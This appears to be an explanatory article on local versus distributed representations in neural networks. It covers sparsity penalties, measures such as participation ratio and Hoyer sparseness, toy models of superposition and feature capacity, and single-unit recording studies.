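# Distributed representations in neural networks: whether features can be localised, and how sparsity penalties change that

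## What it means for a feature to be local or distributed

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, usually called neurons or units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to it and sends the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, but nobody assigns a meaning to any particular unit, so it is an open question where a trained network holds the information that, say, a photograph shows a kitten. One unit might respond only to kittens, which researchers call a local representation. Or the network might use a distributed representation, in which the information lies in a pattern of activity over hundreds of units that all take part in patterns for other things too.

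Whether features are local matters to anyone who wants to explain a network through its parts. Bereska and Gavves (2024) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that if every unit stood for one thing, understanding a whole network would be about as hard as describing its units and their connections. Most units don't stand for just one thing. One response is to change the network, or the description of it, with a sparsity penalty, which is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises that favours solutions with few nonzero values. Whether this makes features local depends a good deal on what "local" means.

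### Units, features and codes

A layer with n units produces n numbers for each input, and each unit's number is one coordinate of a point in n-dimensional space. A unit may be a neuron in a hidden layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it may also be one channel of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, such as "this text is inside a quoted string". Bereska and Gavves define features more strictly, as components of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, and they allow that humans may have no word for some of them.

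A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times unit 1 plus 0.8 times unit 2. A feature may lie along a direction that matches no single unit. The units provide one basis, or set of axes for describing the space, and rotating those axes gives another.

The table codes the same four concepts in three ways.

| Concept | Local (4 units) | Dense distributed (4 units) | Sparse distributed (8 units) |
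|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 1 0 0 0 | ½ ½ ½ ½ | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| adult cat | 0 1 0 0 | ½ −½ ½ −½ | 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| puppy | 0 0 1 0 | ½ ½ −½ −½ | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| adult dog | 0 0 0 1 | ½ −½ −½ ½ | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |

In the local code, each concept has its own unit. In the dense code, every unit is active for every concept, so only the pattern of positive and negative activations distinguishes kittens from dogs. The sparse code activates two of the eight units for each concept, and each active unit is shared by two of the four concepts. Eight units can represent eight concepts with a local code, or 28 if exactly two units are active at a time. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* places sparse coding between completely distributed representations and "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each represent a single thing.

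### Two claims inside one word

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definition, in which a network represents each entity as a pattern over many computing elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Either condition can hold without the other.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished extended from superposed representations in 1991. As LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts, a representation is *extended* if it uses many units for one item, and *superposed* if the same units serve several items. (Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly, for storing more features than there are units.) Ten units that all respond to kittens and to nothing else form an extended representation that isn't superposed. A single unit that responds to both cats and cars, a stock example of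 a *polysemantic* unit, is shared, though each feature may still be represented by that unit alone. A unit with one meaning is *monosemantic*.

Extension makes a code resistant to damage, since an item spread over ten units still has nine if one is lost, while sharing makes units hard to label, because each one helps represent several items. Van Gelder thought that sharing was the better mark of a distributed code and that it comes in degrees, because two items may share only some of their units.

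Automatic generalisation, another supposed benefit of distributed codes, requires overlapping patterns, not just concepts spread over many units. Hinton and his co-authors imagine a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the changed connections also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. In the sparse code of the table, a lesson about kittens, stored by strengthening the connections out of the active units, carries over at half strength to adult cats and puppies, and not at all to adult dogs. In the dense code, nothing carries over because the four patterns are orthogonal, so the effects cancel. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns prevent interference but also prevent generalisation.

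Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on the scale at which it is examined. Hinton and colleagues called their scheme "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", and considered it compatible with the brain having specialised regions. Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, while two mental images would be two patterns in the same module. A layer or block of units can therefore handle syntax even if no unit inside it means anything alone.

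### Three senses of "localised"

Suppose a researcher reports that a network has localised the feature "kitten" in units 7 and 12. The report could mean any of these:

- **Readable:** someone who sees only units 7 and 12 can tell whether there is a kitten. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the feature from activity.
- **Dependent:** the network's own handling of kittens fails without those units. The usual test is ablation, which replaces their activity with zero or with its average.
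- **Exclusive:** units 7 and 12 do nothing but kittens. Testing this means checking what else excites them and what else breaks when they go.

A feature may be readable from a single unit, depend on a single unit, or be the only feature a unit responds to, but these properties don't always occur together. If a network holds copies of a feature in ten units, a probe can read it from any one of them, but removing any one does no harm because the others remain. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero may respond only to kittens, yet nothing downstream depends on it. A unit that scales the activity of a whole layer may be necessary for representing kittens, but equally necessary for everything else the layer represents.

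The different senses of "local" sometimes agree. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the function of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a more local unit caused a deeper and more specific deficit. This is good evidence for a tiny network that the experimenters had already interpreted, but it does little to justify inferring exclusivity from a deficit in a network that nobody has interpreted.

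### Every claim depends on a basis

The dense code in the table is a rotation of the local code. Multiplying each local pattern by the matrix whose rows are the four dense patterns performs this rotation, turning "1 0 0 0" into "½ ½ ½ ½". The rotation preserves all distances and angles, and applying it again restores the local code, so no information is lost. However, the concept "kitten" now activates four units instead of one.

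The rotation has the opposite effect on the feature "young animal". In the local code, it involves two units, the one for kittens and the one for puppies. After the rotation, the second unit alone carries it, with positive values for kittens and puppies and negative values for the adults. The layer is now distributed with respect to "kitten" but local with respect to "young animal". In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton notes that each neuron must represent something, so "distributed" can only describe a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons. He compares it to calling an object "moving", which also needs a frame of reference.

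Most hidden layers apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special. If a layer's activity only passed through weights, an engineer could rotate the activity, rotate the next layer's weights to match, and get the same outputs, so the choice of basis would be arbitrary. But the common ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which would leave the local code in the table unchanged and erase six of the sixteen entries in the dense one. Bereska and Gavves call a basis with such special axes *privileged*, and add that features in a privileged basis can line up with units but need not. There is much less reason to treat the channels of a residual stream as special, so finding that a feature is not in any one channel is less surprising than finding that it is not in any one hidden neuron.

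### Measuring concentration

A selectivity index scores one unit. A common version is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average over all other classes. For non-negative activity it runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (silent for everything else). Take a unit with average activity 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for each of the other nine: it scores 0.8. A unit that responds at full strength to two classes out of ten, and not at all to the remaining eight, has μ_rest = 1/9 and also scores 0.8. With a thousand classes this two-class unit would score 0.998. High selectivity is therefore weak evidence that a unit is exclusive, and it leaves open how many other units carry the same feature.

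Two further measures take a whole vector x of n numbers. The participation ratio,

PR = (Σx²)² / Σx⁴,

gives an effective number of entries. The sparseness measure that Hoyer introduced,

S = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1),

uses the sum of absolute values, L1, and the root of the sum of squares, L2. It equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size.

For (1,0,0,0), the participation ratio (PR) and the sparseness (S) are both 1. For (1,1,1,1), PR = 16/4 = 4 and S = 2 − 4/2 = 0. The vector (3,1,0,0) falls between these. Its squares sum to 10 and its fourth powers to 82, so PR = 100/82, or about 1.22 effective units. Its L1 norm is 4 and its L2 norm is √10, so S = 2 − 4/3.162, or about 0.74. Two units are active, but one dominates, which makes PR lower and S higher than if both were equally active.

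Both measures also change when a vector is rotated, as a measure of localisation should. SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) shows that, in two dimensions, a vector of fixed length has sparseness 1 when it points along an axis and 0 when it is at 45 degrees to the axes.

The participation ratio and the sparseness respond differently when the layer grows. Adding four silent units to (3,1,0,0) leaves the participation ratio at 1.22 but raises the sparseness to 0.86, so sparseness values from layers of different widths are hard to compare. Duplicating every unit of (1,0,0,0) doubles the participation ratio and lowers the sparseness to 0.77. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, would count that change as a defect, since one of their six criteria is that cloning a vector should not change its sparsity. Of the fifteen measures they tested, only the Gini index, borrowed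 from the study of income inequality, met all six. Whether the change is a defect in a measure of localisation is less clear, because someone who wants to know how many units to remove cares whether there are two copies.

Hoyer's formula can show how many units carry a feature, if applied to a layer's responses to that feature, or how many features a unit serves, if applied to that unit's responses to many features. The second use addresses the other of van Gelder's two questions. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) applied a version of it to brain scans, using the weights of each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) on 66 object properties. They found sparser weights in regions selective for faces and body parts than in early visual cortex. Each voxel pools many neurons, so sparse voxel weights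 are compatible with almost any code among the neurons inside it.

We can also apply the formula to a unit's incoming weights. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) does this with the inverse participation ratio, 1/PR, which physicists use to distinguish a state spread over a whole system from one concentrated on a few sites. Here "localised" means that the unit responds to a small region of the input image, which is separate from how many units carry a feature.

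The participation ratio is also often used to measure the dimensionality of activity, which is unrelated to localisation in units. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes it from the eigenvalues of a layer's covariance matrix, which are the variances of the layer's activity along the matrix's principal axes. This gives the number of dimensions that the activity effectively fills, and rotation does not change it. With all four concepts equally frequent, the local and dense codes in the table both score exactly 3, though the local code uses one unit per concept and the dense code uses four. The term can also refer to a different quantity. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses "participation ratio" for L1/L2, which is 2 for (1,1,1,1), not 4.

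### Penalties and where to put them

L0, the number of non-zero entries in a vector, is the most literal measure of sparsity, but it makes a poor training target. A tiny non-zero value counts as much as a huge one, so the derivative doesn't indicate which way to adjust the value. Hurley and Rickard also note that the only sure way to find the sparsest solution under L0 is exhaustive search. Researchers usually penalise L1 instead.

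An L1 penalty produces exact zeros where an L2 penalty does not. Suppose the error is half the squared distance between a pair of activities and (3, 1). Adding an L1 penalty of strength 1 subtracts 1 from each activity, stopping at zero, which gives (2, 0). Adding half the squared L2 norm instead halves both activities to (1.5, 0.5), so their participation ratio stays at 1.22.

The L1 norm of an activity pattern depends on the basis. The patterns "1 0 0 0" and "½ ½ ½ ½" have the same L2 norm, but L1 is 1 for the local pattern and 2 for the dense one. An L1 penalty on activity therefore favours aligning features with individual units, which an L2 penalty does not. But halving every activity and doubling the next layer's weights also halves L1, without making the features more local or changing what the network computes. Hoyer's factorisations allowed the same rescaling, and he prevented it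 by fixing the L2 norm of the coefficients.

A group penalty divides the entries into predefined groups and adds up the L2 norm of each group, often weighted by group size. For (3,1,0,0), pairing the first two entries gives a penalty of √10 + 0, about 3.16, while pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 3 + 1 = 4. The penalty tends to push whole groups to zero. Within a group that stays active, it is the same for one unit as for many with the same L2 norm, so it can confine a function to one group while leaving the code within that group fully distributed.

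Any of these penalties can go in several places:

- on activations, so that few units are active for any one input;
- on weights, so that few connections remain;
- on groups of weights or units, so that whole blocks fall silent;
- on a decoder (another name for a probe), so that it reads a feature from few units;
- on a dictionary fitted after training, as in a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list.

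Sparsity penalties on activations, weights and groups change the network during training, whereas a sparse decoder or dictionary changes only how the network is described. A decoder that succeeds with three units shows that the feature can be read from those three, but the network may well use three hundred.

Whether a sparsity constraint produces local features depends on what is constrained and on the data. Hoyer's method approximates a set of images as sums of basis images, each multiplied by a coefficient, with no negative numbers allowed. On one set of face photographs, setting the sparseness of the basis images to 0.8 gave local parts of faces. Applying the same constraint to the coefficients instead gave basis images that each covered a whole face. On patches of natural scenes, however, constraining only the coefficients, to a sparseness of 0.85, gave small oriented edges.

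Features can be sparse in the data itself. Most text is not inside a quoted string and most photographs contain no kitten, so these features are absent from most inputs with or without a sparsity penalty. This kind of sparsity can work against local codes. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy network that passes five features through two units. As the features become rarer, the units represent more of them, so more features have to share units. A penalty on activations, by contrast, increases the training loss when many units are active at once.

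Weights can also become concentrated without a sparsity penalty. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) trained small networks, with no sparsity term, to distinguish inputs with short-range correlations from inputs with long-range ones. They varied how far the input values departed from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. With Gaussian inputs, the units' weights stayed spread over the whole input. When the values were pushed towards two extremes, the weights became concentrated in a small region. Attributing concentrated weights or activity to a sparsity penalty therefore requires a comparison with a second network trained on the same data without the penalty.

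## Theory of why networks spread features across units

A layer may spread its features over its units because it has more features to carry than units to carry them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea on networks that only squeeze a list of features through a narrow layer and rebuild the list on the other side. The input x holds n numbers, one per feature. The hidden layer has m units, with m smaller than n, and the network computes

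h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i: an active feature adds wᵢ, scaled by its strength, to the units' activity. To read the feature back, the network measures how far the activity points along the same wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

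If feature i is read along its direction wᵢ, the reading also includes wᵢ·wⱼ times the strength of every other active feature j. This error, called interference, disappears only if the directions are all at right angles, and m units allow at most m such directions. A network with more than m features to represent must therefore drop some of them or represent them with interference.

### Three features in two units

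Suppose there are three equally important features, each either on (1) or off (0), and two units. Set the biases to zero and place the directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair of directions has an inner product of −0.5. The table shows what the network does in each possible case. The cases are the same whichever one or two features are chosen.

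| Features on | Hidden activity | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same example and points out that no decoder could correct the last row, because three active features produce the same hidden activity as none.

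If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³. For p = 0.1 this is 0.0165. Giving two features a unit each and dropping the third produces a loss of 1 whenever the third feature is on, or 0.1 on average. Sharing therefore has about one-sixth of the expected loss at p = 0.1, and its loss stays lower until p reaches about 0.457.

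With a bias of p, the two-feature code can output the dropped feature's average instead of zero, which lowers its expected error from p to p(1 − p). If only this code gets a bias, the crossover moves down to p = 1/3. But training adjusts the biases and the lengths of the directions in either code, and when both codes are adjusted this way, sharing never does worse, though its advantage fades as features become common. If the three shared directions have a squared length of 2/3 and every bias is p, each output before the ReLU is the feature's value, minus the average of the three values, plus p. The expected error at that stage is p(1 − p), the same as for the two-feature code. The ReLU then raises any negative outputs to zero, which is the correct value because they occur only for features that are off. This lowers the error whenever p is below 2/3, though at p = 0.5 it falls only from 0.25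 to 0.240.

A negative bias can instead remove positive interference. When two units represent five features, the feature directions form a pentagon, and each has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours. A single active feature therefore adds a positive amount to its neighbours' outputs, which the ReLU lets through. Stretching the directions to a squared length of 1.45 and setting the biases to −0.45 cancels this interference, and a feature at full strength still gives an output of 1. However, a feature at half strength gives 0.28 instead of 0.5.

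In the three-feature code, feature 1 lies along unit 1 alone, while features 2 and 3 use both units. Silencing unit 1 erases feature 1. It also lowers the reading of feature 2 or 3 from 1 to 0.75 when that feature is on alone. An experimenter who tested only feature 1 would conclude that it is localised in unit 1, but would miss that the other two features also use that unit.

Even this partial localisation depends on how the feature directions happen to line up with the axes. Rotating all three directions by 30 degrees replaces W with OW, where O is a rotation matrix. The outputs stay the same because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, but feature 3 now lies along unit 2 alone, and feature 1 uses both units. No rotation can put more than one of the three features on an axis.

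### Why rare features share more

Dropping a feature adds to the loss every time the feature occurs, so the expected loss is proportional to p. In the three-feature code, sharing adds to the loss only when features occur together, which happens at a rate of roughly p². Dropping a feature therefore adds 6 times as much expected loss as sharing when p is 0.1, and 66 times as much when p is 0.01. This is why sparsity in the data pushes a network towards more superposition.

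The argument depends on the ReLU. Without it, a feature active on its own would produce −0.5 instead of 0 on each of the other two outputs. For rare features, the expected loss would be about 1.5p, which is more than the loss from dropping one feature. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has units.

The best layout also depends on the importance of each feature. Suppose the third feature has importance v and the other two have importance 1. Instead of forming a triangle, the network could put feature 3 directly opposite feature 2 on unit 2 and leave unit 1 to feature 1. This layout produces errors only when features 2 and 3 are active together, giving a loss of p²(1 + v). With p = 0.1, zero biases and directions of length 1, the layout with the lowest loss drops feature 3 if v is below 0.11, pairs it with feature 2 if v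 is between 0.11 and 0.22, and forms a triangle for larger v up to 1. With p = 0.01, storing feature 3 reduces the loss once v exceeds about 0.01.

Trained toy networks show the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues gave one network 20 features and 5 units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, first as opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. The less important features started sharing dimensions first. In smaller networks, the best layout changed abruptly as importance and rarity varied, which the researchers compare to phase changes in physics.

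Even when features are rare, a layer may not represent all of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers the case where all features are equally important, and distinguishes partial representation, in which the layer represents more than m features but not all n, from full representation, in which it represents all n. It counts the represented features using a participation ratio of the lengths of the features' direction vectors.

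Real features aren't independent, and this affects which ones share a dimension. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to take opposing directions, because their interference did little harm. Features that always occurred together tended to get separate dimensions. If there were too few dimensions, these features moved close together, and eventually the network merged them and stored only their sum. This suggests that a unit might respond to both cats and cars because photographs rarely show both, so sharing the unit does little harm. It also suggests that features sharing a unit should often be unrelated in meaning.

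### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a layer each feature receives. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. Two opposite features have capacity 1/2 each. In the triangle, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of units. The total can never exceed the number of units. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replicated the toy network and found that total capacity reached this limit while the network represented more features than it had units.

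If features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the feature and its reading before the bias and ReLU. A capacity of 2/3 therefore means one third of the variance in that reading comes from other features.

Capacity depends on how much directions overlap, so rotation does not change it. The dense code for kittens, cats, puppies and dogs used four units per concept, but its four patterns were at right angles, so each concept had capacity 1. A code can therefore be fully distributed without any superposition.

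Training divides a limited total capacity among the features. Scherlis and colleagues show that, at the lowest loss, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature whose return stays above this level even at capacity 1 gets a whole dimension, and one whose return is too low even at capacity 0 gets nothing. They worked this out exactly for a network with squaring units that predicts a weighted sum of squared features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss is

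(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The kurtosis k is the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is large when most of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. The first term penalises representing features at the wrong strength, the second penalises interference, and only the first grows with k. Features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set by the total capacity. Below this band they are absent, and above it they have a dimension each.

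The band is empty at k = 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution, and sharing is never beneficial below that. A feature that is usually zero and takes a value of ±c with probability p has k = 1/p, so sharing requires p below 1/3. At p = 0.1 the band runs from 0.22λ to λ, and at p = 0.01 from 0.02λ to λ. The threshold of 3 is specific to this network, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying it to others. The geometry also varies between models. Elhage and colleagues found triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, whereas in the squaring network all the sharing features formed one large, less regular block.

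### Sharing when the axes matter

The hidden layer in the models described so far has no activation function, so nothing ties its features to individual units. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden units. With 10 features and 5 units, common features each had their own unit. As features became rarer, units began to represent several each, and some networks contained both kinds of unit. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these results describe the best solutions more than what a single training run produces. The task also didn't really require the hidden ReLU, and training found weights that bypassed its effect where possible.

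A harder task removed that weakness because the network could not do it without the hidden ReLU. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden units. Common features also got their own units here, while rare features shared units. Many of the shared units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest responses would come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would think the unit represented just that feature.

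The choice of training loss can determine whether features spread across units. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100. Each feature then used 5 to 7 units, and each unit contributed to 10 to 12 features. Rare features and a shortage of units were therefore not enough to make features share units in this task.

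### Spreading without a shortage of units

A network can also spread features across units when it has enough units to give each feature its own. If a layer has no preferred basis, as in the first toy network, nothing in training favours the one rotation that lines features up with units, so two features in a two-unit layer will usually each use both units.

Another reason to spread a feature across units is protection against noise. If ten units each carry "kitten" at full strength, with independent noise on every unit, averaging them cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth, but this benefit comes from the extra activity. If their total squared activity is limited to that of one unit, each carries the feature at 0.32 of full strength, and the best reading is as noisy as that of a single unit. Spreading also protects against the loss of a unit, and this doesn't depend on extra activity.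 Silencing one of the four units in the dense code lowers each concept's own reading from 1 to 0.75, while in the local code it erases one concept. Training that randomly silences units should therefore favour spreading even if total activity is limited.

Networks may also spread an object across units because they represent its properties separately. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe (1989). With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one per combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and shape, and represents a green square by activating two of them. A dense code can also label all 16 objects with four on-or-off units, which have 16 possible states together, but none of these units has to represent a colour or a shape.

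The compositional code distributes an object across units but represents its features locally, with one unit for green and another for square. The local code instead gives each object its own unit, so information about "red" is spread across the units for red objects. A linear probe can read "red" by adding up those units, although Olah would not say that this code has a "red" feature.

Composition and superposition compete for a layer's states, and a layer of m on-or-off units has only 2ᵐ of them. If n features can occur in every combination, the layer must distinguish 2ⁿ inputs, so n cannot exceed m. If features never occur together, the layer can store up to 2ᵐ of them. Sparse features fall in between. They can combine, but most combinations almost never happen, and superposition uses the states those combinations would have needed. Olah concludes that two advantages often credited together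 to distributed codes trade off against each other. Composition allows generalisation from one case to similar ones, as in Hinton's example of chimpanzees and onions, while superposition allows a layer to store more features than it has units.

### Which kinds of spreading an observer can undo

Rotation is the easiest to undo, and Olah calls it trivial because it leaves the geometry of the features unchanged. An observer who knows the right axes can rotate the activity back. Redundant copies are also easy to undo, by pooling the units that carry the same feature. A compositional code does not need undoing, because describing the parts explains the whole. Eight descriptions, one for each of four colours and four shapes, cover all 16 coloured shapes, and the number of descriptions saved grows quickly with more kinds of parts.

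Superposition is harder because m axes can give separate coordinates to at most m features. The observer needs more directions than there are units, and input sparse enough to make the readings unambiguous. Even an observer who knows the directions in the triangle perfectly cannot tell three active features from none.

How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues analyse two features stored in opposite directions on a single unit, where each feature is active with probability p. A ReLU decoder accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and rises towards 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder accounts for 50% however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a network can decode well with a ReLU.

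The survey by Shi and colleagues gives the general form of this gap between the layer widths that different decoders need. Suppose that at most k out of d features are active at once. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activity can recover the active features exactly from a layer whose width grows as k log(d/k), provided the feature directions meet certain conditions. A single linear decoder that must work for every such input needs a width that grows nearly as k². Both results assume that the feature directions are known, but in a trained network they must be estimated, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

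Superposition also complicates the connections between features. In the triangle, the combined weights WᵀW connect every feature to the other two with strength −0.5, although the features are unrelated in the task. Someone who read these weights literally would wrongly conclude that the task requires each feature to suppress the others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central problem for explaining how a network works in general rather than just on one example.

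### From toy networks to trained ones

The toy results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of them before publication, and the worked example can be checked with arithmetic alone. It remains uncertain how much the results explain about networks trained on real data. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the contrast between clean and mixed units would probably carry over to those networks, but they were much less sure about the geometric shapes.

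The theory is hard to test on a language model, mainly because nobody has a list of the model's features to count and compare with the number of units. In the toy network, the experimenter chooses the features. The theory predicts what a network would do if its inputs consisted of many rare, roughly independent features that add up linearly, but it does not establish that a trained network has such features.

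There are reasons to doubt that every feature corresponds to a single direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the activity in one layer of an image classifier as it processed a picture of a cougar, and the network labelled it a cheetah. If the direction of the activity determined which features were present and its length only their strength, the label should have stayed the same. Shi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves, and some concepts in several dimensions. These findings don't rule out superposition for other features, but they make "one feature, one direction" an approximation, and it is unknown how widely it holds.

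Work on scaling by Liu and colleagues (2025), also described in the survey, provides the closest quantitative link to real models. A toy model with strong superposition predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width. In openly available language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the analysis treats each token (a word or word fragment) as a feature and examines only the final layer, which turns activity into predictions. It does not test the layers in between.

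Even if trained networks use superposition, it may not be why their units are mixed. Rotation and redundancy can also produce mixed units, and so can chance during training when a layer has more units than it needs. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody had measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model as of September 2026. The cause matters for sparsity penalties because a penalty that favours the unit axes could reverse a rotation without harming the network, but removing superposition from a layer of fixed width means representing fewer features.

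## Recordings of single units in trained networks

The most direct way to study a trained network's code is to record the activity of one unit at a time while presenting many inputs. Neuroscientists have long done the same with living neurons. They found, for example, a cell in a human hippocampus that responded selectively to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Psychologists disagreed about how to interpret such cells, and the dispute prompted a series of recordings from artificial networks.

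### What a selective cell can show

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that highly selective cells are evidence for local codes. Local models, which have one unit for each familiar word or face, predict such cells. He thought that parallel distributed processing (PDP), the approach of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, predicts neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. Selective neurons often respond weakly to a few other things too, but so do the units of local models. In one well-known model of reading, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partially activates the unit for "blue", because the words share letters. Bowers therefore judged whether a code was local by how many things a neuron codes for, not by how many make it respond.

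In their 2010 reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland pointed out that this defence weakens the evidence. If a unit in a local code can respond to several things, a recording can't easily distinguish it from a unit in a distributed code. In the reading model, the knowledge is local. The connections of a single unit encode that "time" is a word, and removing the unit removes that knowledge. A recording shows only when a unit is active, and both local and distributed knowledge can produce distributed activity.

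Plaut and McClelland also objected that experimenters test too few stimuli. A typical study found one neuron out of 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another, but its response to other faces is unknown. Suppose each neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 objects a person knows, and an experimenter shows 100 of those objects at random. About 39% of the neurons will respond to at least one object shown, and 77% of those will respond to exactly one, so a distributed code would look mostly local. The figure of 100 objects per neuron is realistic, since Plaut and McClelland cite an estimate of 50 to 150 for the region around the hippocampus.

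Their last objection concerns what counts as "one thing". A single unit for toast can't distinguish buttered toast from plain. Giving every piece of toast its own unit doesn't help, because recognising a new piece would then depend on many units for old ones. This is a good argument against a brain that uses only local codes, but it doesn't rule out a mixture in which some units are local.

Plaut and McClelland also denied that PDP predicts uninterpretable units. In their view, training determines the code, and activity should be denser when similar inputs need similar outputs and sparser when they need different outputs, as in recognising faces. This makes the theory hard to refute with single-unit recordings, since almost any result is compatible with it. But it also shifts the dispute to which tasks make networks learn selective units, which experiments can answer. Artificial networks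 also largely remove the sampling problem, because an experimenter can present every input when the set is small and artificial.

### When small networks learn local codes

In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one step to the next, to repeat lists of up to nine words. Each of the 1,000 possible words combined three of 30 letters (some of them pairs such as "ou"). Each network had 200 hidden units and learned a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. For comparison, other networks saw the same words one at a time.

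After training, the researchers presented all 1,000 words one at a time and scored each hidden unit for each letter. The score was the smallest difference between the unit's activity for a word with the letter and its activity for a word without the letter. A positive score means that the two sets of responses don't overlap, so this test is stricter than comparing averages.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units scoring above 0.5 |
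|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | almost none | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | close to that of familiar words | 14 |

Selective units appeared only when the network had to hold several words from a large vocabulary, and five repetitions gave the same pattern. Bowers and colleagues attribute this to the "superposition catastrophe", the ambiguity that arises when a network adds several distributed patterns. The sparse code for kittens, cats, puppies and dogs in the first section has this problem. A kitten and an adult dog together give 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0, and so do an adult cat and a puppy. The local code distinguishes the two pairs, giving 1 0 0 1 for the first and 0 1 1 0 for the second. With 30 words, the network could resolve most ambiguities by favouring familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new ones. With 300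 words, too many familiar combinations fitted each sum for this to work.

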